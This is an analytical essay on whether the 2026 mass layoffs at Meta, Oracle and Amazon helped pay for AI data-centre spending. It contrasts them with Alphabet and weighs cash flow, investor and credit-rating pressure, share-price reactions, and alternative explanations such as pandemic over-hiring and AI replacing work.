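Alphabet was on course for about $200 billion of capital spending without a mass layoff, so high capital spending does not by itself force a company to make one. Alphabet also covered a cash shortfall by means that were open to the other three companies. Its example does not show why Meta, Oracle or Amazon cut jobs, because a company can choose to pay for part of an investment with layoffs even if it doesn't have to.

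Having more money may partly explain why Google avoided a mass layoff when Oracle and Amazon did not. Oracle's capex was 174% of its operating cash flow in fiscal 2026, and Amazon's free cash flow in 2025 was $11.2 billion, less than a sixth of Alphabet's. Meta was much closer to Alphabet financially, so money explains less of the difference between those two.

| | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
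| Free cash flow, 2025 | $73.3 billion | $43.6 billion |
| Free cash flow, January–March 2026 | $10.1 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Free cash flow, January–September 2026 | −$4.8 billion | $11.1 billion |
| Cash and marketable securities, end of 2025 | $126.8 billion | $81.6 billion |
| Those reserves as a share of first 2026 capex guidance (midpoint) | 70% | 65% |

Meta had more free cash flow than Alphabet in the quarter before it announced its layoffs, and its reserves were nearly as large relative to its spending plans. A lack of cash therefore cannot explain why Meta carried out a mass layoff and Google did not.

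Profit better explains the difference. Depreciation equaled 6.6% of Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter, while depreciation and amortization equaled 10.6% of Meta's in the first half of the year. Google also rents out much of its new computing capacity. Its cloud revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and at the 36.2% margin Gerut reports, the division earned about $11.1 billion in operating income, up from $3.6 billion a year earlier. That increase was more than two and a half times the rise in Alphabet's total depreciation. Meta had no comparable business that charged customers directly for using its servers.

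But other companies cut jobs while their cloud businesses were growing. Amazon, whose cloud business is larger than Google's, cut 30,000 corporate jobs, and Oracle cut staff while its cloud contracts were multiplying.

Meta also had to meet its public profit target, while Alphabet seems to have set none. In February the Bernstein analyst Mark Shmulik asked Ashkenazi whether Alphabet had a target for operating income or free cash flow. She described how the company chose its investments and said it wanted to stay financially healthy, but gave no figure.

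Alphabet then let its operating margin fall from 36.1% in the first quarter to about 34% in the second and about 32% in the third. The hypothetical 10% layoff would have added only 1.2 percentage points to the third-quarter margin, a little over a quarter of the decline. A company with a public profit target might still have considered that gain worthwhile.

### The 2023 layoff and slower reductions

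Google's 2023 layoff is a weak explanation for why it needed no mass layoff in 2026, because Meta and Amazon had also made large layoffs in 2022 and 2023. If the 12,000 people Google laid off were about 6% of its workforce, it had about 200,000 employees beforehand, and Alphabet was back to about 190,000 by September 2025. Later hiring had offset much of the savings from the 2023 cuts before the largest increases in capex began.

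Google may have reduced its staff gradually, and this possibility is harder to dismiss. Voluntary exits, unfilled vacancies and small cuts can save as much as a mass layoff if they continue for long enough, and they attract far less attention. Through September 2025, these measures at most slowed the growth of Google's workforce. If Google sped them up in 2026, part of the difference from Meta would be in how the two companies cut staff, and the number of people who left Google would matter more than the lack of a layoff announcement.

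Spending on employees does not suggest hidden cuts. In the first quarter of 2026, higher pay contributed to higher costs in research, marketing and administration, and Ashkenazi attributed the increase in research pay to AI talent. Alphabet's share-based pay was $8.6 billion in the third quarter, 36% more than a year earlier. As at Meta, however, rising stock awards could hide savings from departures.

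### Grouping Google with Meta and Oracle

The Financial Times was right to leave Google out of its July count of job cuts. The evidence that layoffs were paying for AI was much weaker for Google's June cloud cuts than for the cuts at Meta and Oracle. Articles that made this claim about Google relied on one secondhand remark about reinvestment, and the number of jobs cut was unknown. Meta's chief executive had explained the trade-off between jobs and AI spending to his employees, and Oracle had reported that its headcount fell by 21,000.

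The June cuts also make little sense as a signal to investors, because Google did not announce them, even though they came at about the time of the share sale, when Alphabet had good reason to look careful with money. Outsiders learned of the cuts from employees.

Google does resemble the other companies in its financing. Like Oracle, it sold tens of billions of dollars of new shares, and like Meta, it ran short of free cash flow by the third quarter. It had also taken on obligations extending well beyond 2026, and its third-quarter filing listed $1.08 trillion of commitments, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026).

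## What shareholders and lenders wanted, and how they reacted

By the autumn of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle were all spending more on capex than their businesses brought in, so all four had reason to care what investors thought. Shareholders and lenders wanted somewhat different things, because if the data centers succeed, shareholders keep the extra profit, while lenders get only their interest and their money back. In *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*, Ranganathan quotes Brad Briner, who chairs North Carolina's public investment authority, on bondholders' position: "We get the downside risks but don't get as much upside."

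### How investor pressure can lead to layoffs

Layoffs can be attractive to a company even if investors don't ask for them. If the stock market values a company at 20 times its yearly profit, a lasting yearly saving adds 20 times its after-tax amount to the company's market value. Meta's layoffs save about $3.2 billion a year, or $2.7 billion after tax, which would be worth about $55 billion at that multiple. The gain is smaller if investors think the people who left were bringing in revenue.

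Managers share in such gains because technology companies pay them partly in stock. A falling share price also makes it more expensive to keep other employees. After a 10% fall, a company has to grant 11% more shares to give someone the same $100,000 of stock, and each new share dilutes the existing ones.

Whether chief executives earn more by cutting jobs is less clear. *Layoffs, Top Executive Pay, and Firm Performance* (Hallock, 1998) found that American companies with recent layoffs paid their chief executives more, but the difference disappeared after accounting for company size and other characteristics. At Meta, outside shareholders can do little besides complain or sell their shares, because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

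Lenders apply pressure by charging higher interest. Oracle issued $43 billion of notes in fiscal 2026. One extra percentage point of interest on that much new borrowing would cost $430 million a year, equal to the annual pay of 4,500 employees at Oracle's median.

Credit ratings affect the interest rate a company pays on its debt. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, and many funds buy only bonds with an investment-grade rating. The lowest such rating from S&P is BBB-, and investors call anything below it junk. A company rated just above junk can protect its rating by building less, selling shares or cutting costs.

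### What investors asked for

Analysts' questions on earnings calls are good evidence of what investors wanted. In 2026 analysts asked Alphabet how it would offset depreciation and whether it had a profit target, and they asked Meta about its off-balance-sheet commitments. They did not propose layoffs in those questions, though a request for "efficiencies" could include them.

Oracle's investors asked mostly about revenue and OpenAI. Ford and King (2025), in *Oracle slides by most since January on mounting AI spending*, report that Kirk Materne of Evercore ISI said investors wanted to know how Oracle could adjust its spending if OpenAI's demand changed. Mark Murphy of JP Morgan wrote that investors seemed to expect capital spending to produce revenue faster than it did. On the December 2025 earnings call, Oracle's principal financial officer, Doug Kehring, said the company was committed to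 keeping its investment-grade rating, which gave managers a reason to control every cost, including pay.

In October 2026, Melissa Otto of S&P Global wrote that Meta's investors still wanted to know more clearly how its spending would lead to shareholder returns, according to Gerut.

Investors had been much blunter in 2022. That October, Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter Capital published an open letter to Zuckerberg, *Time to Get Fit*, asking Meta to cut its spending on staff by at least 20% and its yearly capex by at least $5 billion. A month later the hedge fund TCI told Alphabet that it had too many employees and paid them too much. Meta announced 11,000 layoffs two weeks after Gerstner's letter, and Alphabet announced 12,000 in January 2023.

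Gerstner wanted Meta to cut both staff and capex, so his letter is not evidence that shareholders want companies to dismiss people in order to build more. But executives learned from it that large investors notice headcount when spending rises.

Reporters and commentators inferred much of the pressure from shareholders and lenders that was described in 2026. Business Report's *Slashing jobs to fund AI*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article, presented the layoffs as a bet that smaller workforces could help pay for AI. IEEE ComSoc described a "game of chicken" in capital planning. *Tech’s Layoff Wave Is a Hiring Problem Wearing an AI Costume* (Flanagan, 2026) quotes RBC analyst Rishi Jaluria as saying of Oracle that "the money has to come from somewhere". These interpretations are reasonable, but none identifies a shareholder or lender who asked for job cuts.

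### Share prices after capex news

The four moves below all followed quarterly results that included news about capital spending.

| Results | Share-price move | Capex news | Other news in the same results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, December 2025 | −11% at the next close | guidance raised by $15 billion to about $50 billion | cloud sales slightly below estimates |
| Oracle, June 2026 | about −7% after hours | $5.7 billion over guidance; plan to raise $40 billion | revenue and profit above estimates |
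| Meta, October 2026 | more than +5% after hours | low end of guidance raised by $5 billion | revenue above estimates; large legal charge |
| Alphabet, October 2026 | −13% the next day | guidance for 2026 unchanged | slower growth in search advertising |

Oracle's two share price falls suggest that its shareholders disliked higher capex. The June fall is the stronger evidence, because the rest of the results were good. But The Next Web's *Oracle spent $55.7 billion on data centres in a single year* points out that the shares had climbed 35% in the previous three months. Investors who already expected good results had little reason to pay more for the shares when the results came out.

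Meta's case is harder to interpret. Besides the news in the table, investors learned that free cash flow had turned negative, and the New Mexico penalty had come only hours earlier. The shares rose anyway, which Gerut attributes to revenue growth and the progress of Meta's new AI tools. We can't infer from the increase what investors thought of the capex by itself, let alone of the layoffs six months earlier.

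After-hours prices come from relatively few trades and can reverse the next day. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 2.58%, probably in the first session after Meta's results. The News International's *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off* (2026) attributed the fall to renewed worry about the cost of AI infrastructure. To measure the effect of one announcement, researchers look for a day without other company news and subtract the part of the share-price move that the wider market explains.

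Alphabet's fall a week later erased about $500 billion of market value, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Cracks start to widen in AI boom* (2026). *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) attributes the fall to disappointing search advertising, which had slowed partly because people were using Google's AI mode. Alphabet was also the only one of the four companies without a mass layoff, but laying off a tenth of its staff would have been worth perhaps $100 billion at 20 times after-tax savings, a fifth of what the company lost that day.

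Amazon's shares fell in February after it forecast $200 billion of capital spending. In October it reported sharply lower free cash flow and revenue below estimates. The next day the Nasdaq fell more than 3.5%, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026). The chipmaker Intel lost more than a quarter of its value that day after a poor forecast, so investors were reacting to more than Amazon's spending.

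### Share prices after layoff news

The layoff announcements are hardly better tests. Amazon announced its first 14,000 cuts two days before its quarterly results, and Meta announced its layoffs six days before it raised its capex guidance. Oracle's layoffs on March 31 should be easier to separate from earnings news because they fell between two quarterly reports, but Bloomberg had already reported the plan and Oracle gave no number, so investors had to guess at the saving.

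A Financial Times analysis from July 2026 compared a larger group of companies. Technology companies that attributed layoffs to AI trailed the Nasdaq by almost 10% over the 30 trading days after the announcement, while companies that gave other reasons trailed it by about 4% (叶, 2026, *为AI投资腾资金？*; Flanagan).

In August the newspaper added that companies' shares had risen the day after fewer than half of the past year's job-cut announcements. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026), a reprint of that article, names the payments company Block and the network equipment maker Cisco as exceptions whose shares rose significantly. Most stocks rise on about half of trading days, so a figure just under half would be close to chance.

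The newspaper's job totals came from company filings and from Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks announced layoffs. Neither the August article nor the two summaries of the July analysis gives the number of companies in the share-price comparison, the newspaper's method of classifying their reasons, or the type of average it used. These details matter because, in a simple average of 20 companies, one stock that trails the index by 60 percentage points lowers the result by three points, half the gap between the two groups.

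Selection is a larger problem. According to the August article, many of the layoffs came from software companies whose shares had already fallen because investors feared competition from AI. These companies have a particular reason to mention AI when they cut jobs, and their shares might have kept trailing the Nasdaq even without layoffs. A fairer comparison would match each company with a similar one that had not cut jobs but whose shares had fallen as much.

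The category "attributed to AI" also combines two different explanations for job cuts. Dorsey said that a smaller team could do more with AI tools, while the software company Atlassian said its cuts would help pay for investment in AI. Meta's executives gave the same explanation as Atlassian, and Zuckerberg rejected Dorsey's. If the Financial Times grouped both kinds of company together, we can't tell from its result which explanation investors disliked.

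A window of 30 trading days is also long enough to include other important news. After Amazon's first round of layoffs and Meta's April announcement, it includes the company's quarterly results. Within weeks after its January round, Amazon forecast $200 billion of capital spending. Any fall in the share price after these layoff announcements could be a reaction to capital spending, which the layoffs were supposed to offset.

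叶 suggests that Amazon and Microsoft denied that AI was behind their cuts to avoid a bad market reaction. That is possible, but Jassy issued his denial nine months before the analysis appeared, and he may simply have been describing his reasons.

### Earlier research on layoffs and stock returns

Older studies mostly used shorter windows, which leave less time for other news to affect the share price. *The Changing Relationship between Job Loss Announcements and Stock Prices* (Farber and Hallock, 2009) examined more than 4,000 announcements by large American companies between 1970 and 1999, using three-day returns adjusted for market movements. The average share-price reaction was negative in the 1970s and moved closer to zero over the following decades.

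The reasons companies gave for layoffs mattered in that period too. *Layoff Announcements* (Palmon, Sun and Tang, 1997) found that shares tended to fall when companies blamed weak demand and rise when they said they wanted to be more efficient. Investors can expect a layoff to lower costs, but it may also be a sign that managers expect less business. The stated reason helps investors decide which matters more.

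Neither the Financial Times result nor this research suggests that shareholders reliably reward layoffs, but the two disagree about layoffs made for efficiency. A company that says AI lets fewer people do the same work is giving an efficiency reason, and the older findings suggest that its shares should rise. Perhaps investors in 2026 suspected that the explanation hid weak demand, or perhaps the group contained too many struggling software companies. The shortfall of almost 10% is also far larger than the average reaction in the older studies, which suggests that the longer window captured much more than the effect of the layoffs.

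### Why S&P downgraded Oracle

Lenders' reasoning is better documented than shareholders', because rating agencies explain their decisions publicly. On July 9, 2026, S&P Global Ratings lowered Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, one step above junk. PPC Land's *S&P cuts Oracle to BBB- as AI buildout widens cash deficit* describes the decision in detail.

S&P said it had underestimated how much Oracle would have to invest. It had expected $60 billion of capex in fiscal 2027, but Oracle's guidance was $90 billion to $95 billion, mainly because of higher component costs and new contracts. S&P now forecast that Oracle would spend nearly $42 billion more cash than it generated that year, up from an earlier forecast of $24 billion.

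S&P also thought Oracle's business was becoming riskier. Renting out cloud infrastructure brought in 27% of revenue in fiscal 2026, and S&P expected that share to reach almost 60% by fiscal 2028. That business needs far more money up front than the database software that had supported the higher rating. OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's contracted future revenue, and if OpenAI could not pay, Oracle might have to find new tenants on worse terms. S&P analyst Andrew Chang told Reuters that Oracle's data center leases last 15 to 19 years, while its customers sign for up to five.

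S&P listed three developments that could bring a further cut, to junk:

- Oracle's adjusted debt stays above 4.5 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA).
- S&P stops believing that Oracle is on a path to positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029.
- S&P takes a negative view of Oracle's AI strategy or of the AI industry as a whole.

PPC Land's account does not mention labor costs or the 21,000 jobs Oracle had cut. S&P cited Oracle's February issue of preferred stock and its planned share sale as evidence that the company was serious about its credit rating.

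In autumn 2025, S&P raised the debt ratio that would trigger a downgrade of Oracle from 3.5 to 4, according to an Investing.com page with the unrelated headline *Pilgrim Global buys Sable Offshore (SOC) shares worth $14.7m*. After S&P downgraded Oracle, Koharki (2026) argued in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* that the agency was still too generous.

Oracle's shares rose 2.7% on the day S&P downgraded the company, according to Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026). S&P had warned a year earlier that it might do so, so many shareholders had probably expected it. The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* noted that the yields on Oracle's ten-year bonds were already closer to those of junk bonds than to those of investment-grade bonds.

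A further cut to Oracle's credit rating would be expensive. Ranganathan reports that the terms of $14 billion of debt for a Michigan data center campus, and the interest on a $10 billion credit line, depend on the rating. Some funds would also have to sell Oracle's bonds. Oracle had about $117 billion of debt in Bloomberg's index of investment-grade American corporate bonds in June, according to The Next Web, more than any other company outside finance.

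### What a layoff is worth to a lender

Layoffs help Oracle's finances more than a comparison with capex suggests, because S&P's debt ratio compares total debt with one year's earnings. At S&P's limit of 4.5, each dollar of lasting annual savings lets Oracle carry $4.50 more debt. Saving $2.0 billion to $4.2 billion a year on payroll would therefore support $9 billion to $19 billion of extra debt, which at the upper end is close to the $20 billion share sale.

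Ranganathan puts Oracle's reported debt of $129.5 billion at about 4.3 times EBITDA, which implies EBITDA of roughly $30 billion. Adding the full payroll saving to EBITDA would lower the ratio to between 3.8 and 4.0. Chang calculates the ratio differently, but he expected it to peak at 4.4, slightly below the limit, so a saving of this size could determine whether Oracle stays under it.

These figures are probably somewhat too high, because analysts often exclude stock pay from EBITDA, in which case cutting it would not change EBITDA. Some of the saving was also already in Oracle's accounts by the end of May. Still, the layoffs may have increased how much Oracle could safely borrow, even though they raised almost no cash that year, and this is the most convincing way they could have helped it build more.

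There is some evidence that credit analysts took lower costs into account. CreditSights' *Oracle April 2026 Forecasts* (2026), published shortly after the layoffs, raised the firm's recommendation on Oracle's debt. CreditSights expected lower gross margins but left its forecast for operating margins unchanged because it also expected lower operating expenses. It attributed the upgrade to "favorable developments and attractive spreads", so part of the reason was that Oracle's bonds had become cheap.

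### The industry's debts and commitments

Oracle was the weakest borrower of the group, but S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecast in August that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX would all have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. S&P generally assumed that revenue would accelerate in 2028 while capex grew more slowly. The threat was much smaller for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, since Ranganathan reports that each had debt of less than one year's EBITDA.

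Borrowing is only part of what these companies owe or have promised to pay. Two widely reported totals for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle measure different things.

| | Nikkei, July 2026 | Bloomberg, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $1.65 trillion | more than $3 trillion |
| What it counts | AI-related obligations that are not on the balance sheet | future spending the companies have committed to |
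| Scope | only obligations linked to AI investment | data centers, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items |

The Nikkei total comes from 金融界's *年内裁员近14万，美科技巨头斥7250亿加码AI，隐性债务超账面* (2026), a machine-written summary. It compares the $1.65 trillion with $1.35 trillion of "debt" on the companies' books. The second figure is too large to be borrowing alone. Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet together had roughly $340 billion of debt in the first half of 2026, and Meta had $150 billion, judging by the article's figures, which would leave Microsoft with more than $850 billion. Nikkei probably counted all liabilities, including unpaid bills and taxes.

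Meta accounted for about $420 billion of the off-balance-sheet total, 2.8 times what was on its books. Its obligations are this large despite its modest borrowing partly because it finances some data centers through ventures and guarantees.

*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reports Bloomberg's count. The October total is almost double the July one, partly because the companies signed new contracts and partly because Bloomberg's count was broader, so the obligations themselves grew by less than the totals suggest. Much of the money in both totals is for electricity, equipment or space that the companies will receive over many years, so neither total is equivalent to a loan that falls due soon. However, the companies may not be able to cancel if demand is weaker than expected.

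These commitments make layoffs look less like a way to raise cash and more like a way to protect profit. A company can take on a 20-year lease without cutting costs today, but the rent will reduce its profit every year once the lease begins.

S&P includes such obligations in its assessment of Oracle. PPC Land reports that S&P added $260 billion of leases due to start between fiscal 2027 and 2029. That is more than eight times Oracle's current EBITDA, so S&P presumably adds each lease to its forecasts when the lease starts, along with the revenue from the new data center.

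### Whether the layoffs reassured investors

Lenders to Oracle did not become more confident after the March layoffs. The annual cost of insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt against default rose from about $141,000 in December 2025 to $215,000 by early August 2026, compared with about $80,000 for similar companies. Oracle's shares had by then halved since June. The layoffs may have prevented a worse reaction, but concern about capital spending, leases and OpenAI outweighed any relief about a smaller wage bill.

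Oracle could still raise money. On November 2, Moody's kept its rating two steps above junk, with a negative outlook, as Oracle prepared to sell $10 billion of notes and $10 billion of shares, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). In June, Oracle had expected to issue no more debt in 2026. Moody's estimated that Oracle's AI program might cost more than $500 billion in total, including chips and leased sites. It said it was concerned about the size of that spending, uncertain financing and Oracle's dependence on OpenAI.

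Shareholders' reactions are harder to judge because few layoff announcements came without other news. Carl-Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Financial Times that many companies announced cuts to "impress" investors. If Meta, Amazon or Oracle had that aim, the cuts had no lasting effect that can be separated from the effect of the companies' financial results. Investors paid far more attention to whether revenue was growing fast enough to justify the spending on data centers.

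## Other explanations for the same cuts

Pressure from investors can explain why a company wants lower costs, but it explains little about whose jobs the company cuts. Managers who have to cut thousands of jobs usually choose them for other reasons. Economists, analysts and the companies themselves have offered five: the company hired too many people during the pandemic, AI now does the work, there were too many managers, a product was failing, or the company preferred to spend its payroll on AI specialists.

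Each explanation predicts something different.

| Explanation | Who should lose their jobs | When | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding AI spending | whoever the company can most easily do without | when capex or depreciation jumps | lower than it would otherwise have been |
| Pandemic over-hiring | teams that grew fastest in 2020–2022 | soon after the hiring boom | falls |
| AI does the work | people whose tasks AI can perform | once the tools are in use | falls, though AI bills rise |
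| Too many managers | middle managers | after years of growth, whatever the capex | falls |
| Weak products | whole teams in failing businesses | when the product closes | falls in that business |
| Different mix of staff | recruiters, support staff, general engineers | alongside expensive hiring | flat or rising |

The claim that the job cuts fund AI spending is hard to test by looking at who left, because a dollar saved on a recruiter buys as much computing as a dollar saved on an engineer. The timing of the cuts and total pay are more useful evidence.

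### Pandemic over-hiring

Enrico Moretti, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks technology executives hired too many people during the pandemic and would rather credit AI with greater efficiency than admit the mistake. 叶 reports that he sees the AI explanation as an easy way out. Fortune (2026) described a similar suspicion among economists after the April jobs report. Rishi Jaluria, the RBC analyst, blames over-hiring too, but says the cuts also free capital for AI.

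The companies' reports show how much each grew. Oracle's figures are for the end of May and the others' are for the end of December, unless the table gives another month.

| | Alphabet | Meta | Amazon | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 118,899 | 44,942 | 798,000 | 136,000 |
| 2020 | 135,301 | 58,604 | 1,298,000 | 135,000 |
| 2021 | 156,500 | 71,970 | 1,608,000 | 132,000 |
| 2022 | 190,234 | 86,482 | 1,541,000 | 143,000 |
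| 2023 | 182,502 | 67,317 | 1,525,000 | 164,000 |
| 2024 | 183,323 | 74,067 | 1,556,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 190,167 (September) | 78,865 | 1,578,000 (September) | 162,000 |
| 2026 | – | 75,472 (June) | 1,595,000 (June) | 141,000 |

Alphabet's column stops in 2025 because the departure of Verily and the arrival of Wiz make later figures hard to compare.

Meta nearly doubled its workforce between 2019 and 2022, apparently over-hiring, but had corrected for that by the end of 2023. It then added about 11,500 people in two years. The 2026 layoffs and other departures brought its headcount back to roughly 67,500, almost the same as at the end of 2023. If Meta had too many people in 2026, it had hired many of them after the pandemic.

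Meta's revenue had also caught up with its workforce, rising from about $1.35 million per employee in 2022 to $2.55 million in 2025. That doesn't prove Meta needed every employee, since advertising revenue can grow without extra work from most of the staff.

Pandemic overhiring explains Oracle's cuts least well. Oracle may have had too many people, but the pandemic wasn't the cause. It had fewer employees in May 2021 than in May 2019, and its jump to 164,000 came with the purchase of Cerner, the health records company, in June 2022. By May 2026 it employed slightly fewer people than just before that deal.

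Amazon's total mostly reflects warehouse hiring, so the table can't show whether pandemic overhiring explains its corporate layoffs. Reuters reported, citing its sources, that Amazon was still correcting its pandemic hiring. The available figures don't rule this out, since Amazon cut 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023 and still had about 350,000 corporate employees in October 2025.

Google fits Moretti's argument least well. By September 2025 Alphabet's headcount was back at its 2022 peak, 60% higher than in 2019. If a workforce enlarged by pandemic hiring were enough to cause a mass layoff, Google should have had one.

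The delay is also a problem for the over-hiring explanation, because the hiring boom ended in 2022. High profits may have let managers keep surplus staff until they had to pay for AI. In that case, the companies had jobs to cut because they had over-hired, and cut them in 2026 because of AI spending. This combined explanation is compatible with Jaluria's view and seems more plausible than over-hiring alone.

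### Work now done by AI

Jack Dorsey gave this reason when he laid off nearly half the staff of his payments company, Block. In early April, Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas said that AI could replace coding functions at technology companies, according to Search Engine Journal (2026). In the same statement, he also said companies were moving budgets to AI at the expense of jobs, which is the funding claim.

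Zuckerberg denied that AI tools were driving the layoffs at Meta, but Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that the company wanted to make teams 60% smaller because of AI. Both could be true if Meta planned to move most of the people taken off those teams to other projects. Gergely also says that about 10% of Meta's engineers lost their jobs in May, the same share as in the company as a whole. If coding tools had been the main reason, engineers should have been laid off at a higher rate than other staff. But AI could also replace other office workers, so the equal rates don't rule out replacement.

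The best-known evidence that AI has reduced employment is about young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering millions of workers up to mid-2025. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared employment by age. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew.

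Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026) repeats the figure as a plain 13% decline. This overstates the decline, because part of the 13% reflects growth in other jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same company, so across-the-board cuts to pay for servers would not produce their result. The pattern also remained when they left out technology companies, which makes pandemic over-hiring in that industry a less likely cause. But the study measures employment, which falls when companies stop recruiting graduates or dismiss people. It is better evidence about hiring than about the layoffs at Meta, Oracle and Amazon.

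Other studies found smaller effects or none. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant change in either and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), of the AI developer Anthropic, found in *Labor market impacts of AI* that unemployment had not risen systematically among exposed American workers. But they also found that people aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant.

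The Danish results are from 2023 and 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot, so they provide little evidence about agents that write and test software by themselves.

### Software work and executives' reasons

Experiments on developers measure more directly whether a company could manage with fewer of them. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomized trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks. At that rate a company could finish the same number of tasks with 21% fewer developers, or keep them all and build more, but the trials don't show which it would choose.

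The research group METR got a different result when it studied experienced programmers working on software they already knew well. It had 16 developers complete 246 tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, although the margin of error included no gain. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to do tasks without AI and dropped out of the comparison. This improvement favors the replacement explanation, since Meta's engineers had even newer tools by May 2026.

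Surveys of executives suggest that many companies cut jobs before AI could do the work. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) surveyed 1,006 executives worldwide in December 2025 for *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance*. Sixty percent had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made large reductions because of AI they had put to use. Jassy was also anticipating AI's effects in June 2025, when he forecast that Amazon would need fewer corporate staff in the next few years.

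A larger survey, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), found much less effect. It covered nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their company in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three. The sample was designed to represent ordinary businesses, including many that barely used AI, which probably explains much of the difference.

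Founder Reports also cites a finding by the research firm Gartner that 80 percent of organizations testing or using "autonomous business technology" had reduced their workforce. The reductions did not correlate with better returns on the investment. If AI had taken over the work, the companies that cut the most jobs should have tended to get the best returns. One would expect Gartner's result if many companies cut jobs because they predicted that AI would take over the work, or for some other reason.

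### Managers and abandoned products

Amazon's executives are the main supporters of the management-layer explanation, but they have not published the breakdown of cuts by level that would test it. Other technology companies have made the same argument, including ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said the cuts it announced in January would remove inefficient layers and that he wanted "to make sure engineers can be engineers again", according to Fortune (2026). ASML benefits from the data center boom but has no comparable building program to pay for, so a company can want fewer managers without needing to fund that kind of construction.

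*2026 Layoffs Tracker* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which runs internet security and delivery services, said most of the people it cut were "measurers", meaning middle managers and back-office staff. This explanation overlaps with the AI one, because AI can collect figures and write progress reports.

If the explanation is right, each remaining manager should have more people to supervise. The cuts should also end, since a company can remove a layer only once. Amazon's smaller rounds in October and December 2026 don't fit the second prediction very well, although neither was a company-wide reorganization.

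Product failures explain some cuts that trackers and headlines attribute to AI. Riemer points out that Meta announced in March that it would close Horizon Worlds, its virtual reality platform, by June. 叶 reports that Microsoft cut 4,800 jobs in July, mostly in its Xbox games business. The company had bought the games company Activision Blizzard for $75 billion less than three years before.

Meta laid off about 1,500 people from Reality Labs in January and about 700 more in the spring, separate from the 8,000 it laid off in the company-wide round. Even if some of the 8,000 also worked on virtual reality, the retreat from the metaverse can't explain most of Meta's cuts unless the company-wide round hit Reality Labs far harder than other divisions.

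Jaluria, quoted by Flanagan, describes technology companies as "moving from one bet to the next". This fits Meta, and it makes it hard to separate cuts made because products were weak from cuts made to fund AI. Reality Labs had lost billions of dollars a year since before the AI boom, and Meta had kept funding it. If a company tolerates a product for years and then closes it when another project needs money, the product was weak all along, but the need for money probably determined when it closed.

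### Fewer people on higher pay

Moretti told the Financial Times that employment in AI was growing rapidly and that technology companies were cutting everything else. By this explanation, the companies are replacing other employees with people who work on AI. If so, cuts and hiring would happen together, headcount would fall, and total pay would stay level or rise.

Meta fits this explanation well, since its share-based pay rose by half while its headcount fell slightly. At a saving of $400,000 per job, Meta would have to cut 25 ordinary positions to hire one researcher on $10 million a year, and all 8,000 layoffs would pay for 320 such researchers.

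Oracle's case supports this explanation less strongly, because its stock pay was flat while its workforce shrank. Alphabet's stock pay rose without a mass layoff, so a company can hire expensive staff without making mass cuts.

Rising pay doesn't altogether refute the claim that the layoffs helped fund AI capital spending, because pay might have risen even faster without them. But any savings Meta spent on researchers were not available for servers.

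### What layoff counts can show

The totals that newspapers quote come from organizations that count different things.

Challenger, Gray and Christmas counts the job cuts that employers in every industry announce in the United States and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put the total at 692,510 for the first eleven months of 2026, 41% lower than a year earlier. The drop is partly due to large cuts to the federal workforce that raised the 2025 figure. Technology companies accounted for 178,450 of the 2026 cuts, up 16%.

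Employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts, about 21% of the total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). In the same months of 2025, they cited it for 54,694.

Layoffs.fyi, which tracks technology layoffs worldwide, had counted 123,305 people laid off at 289 companies by early September 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026). The full-year totals were 122,549 in 2025 and 152,922 in 2024, according to NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs*.

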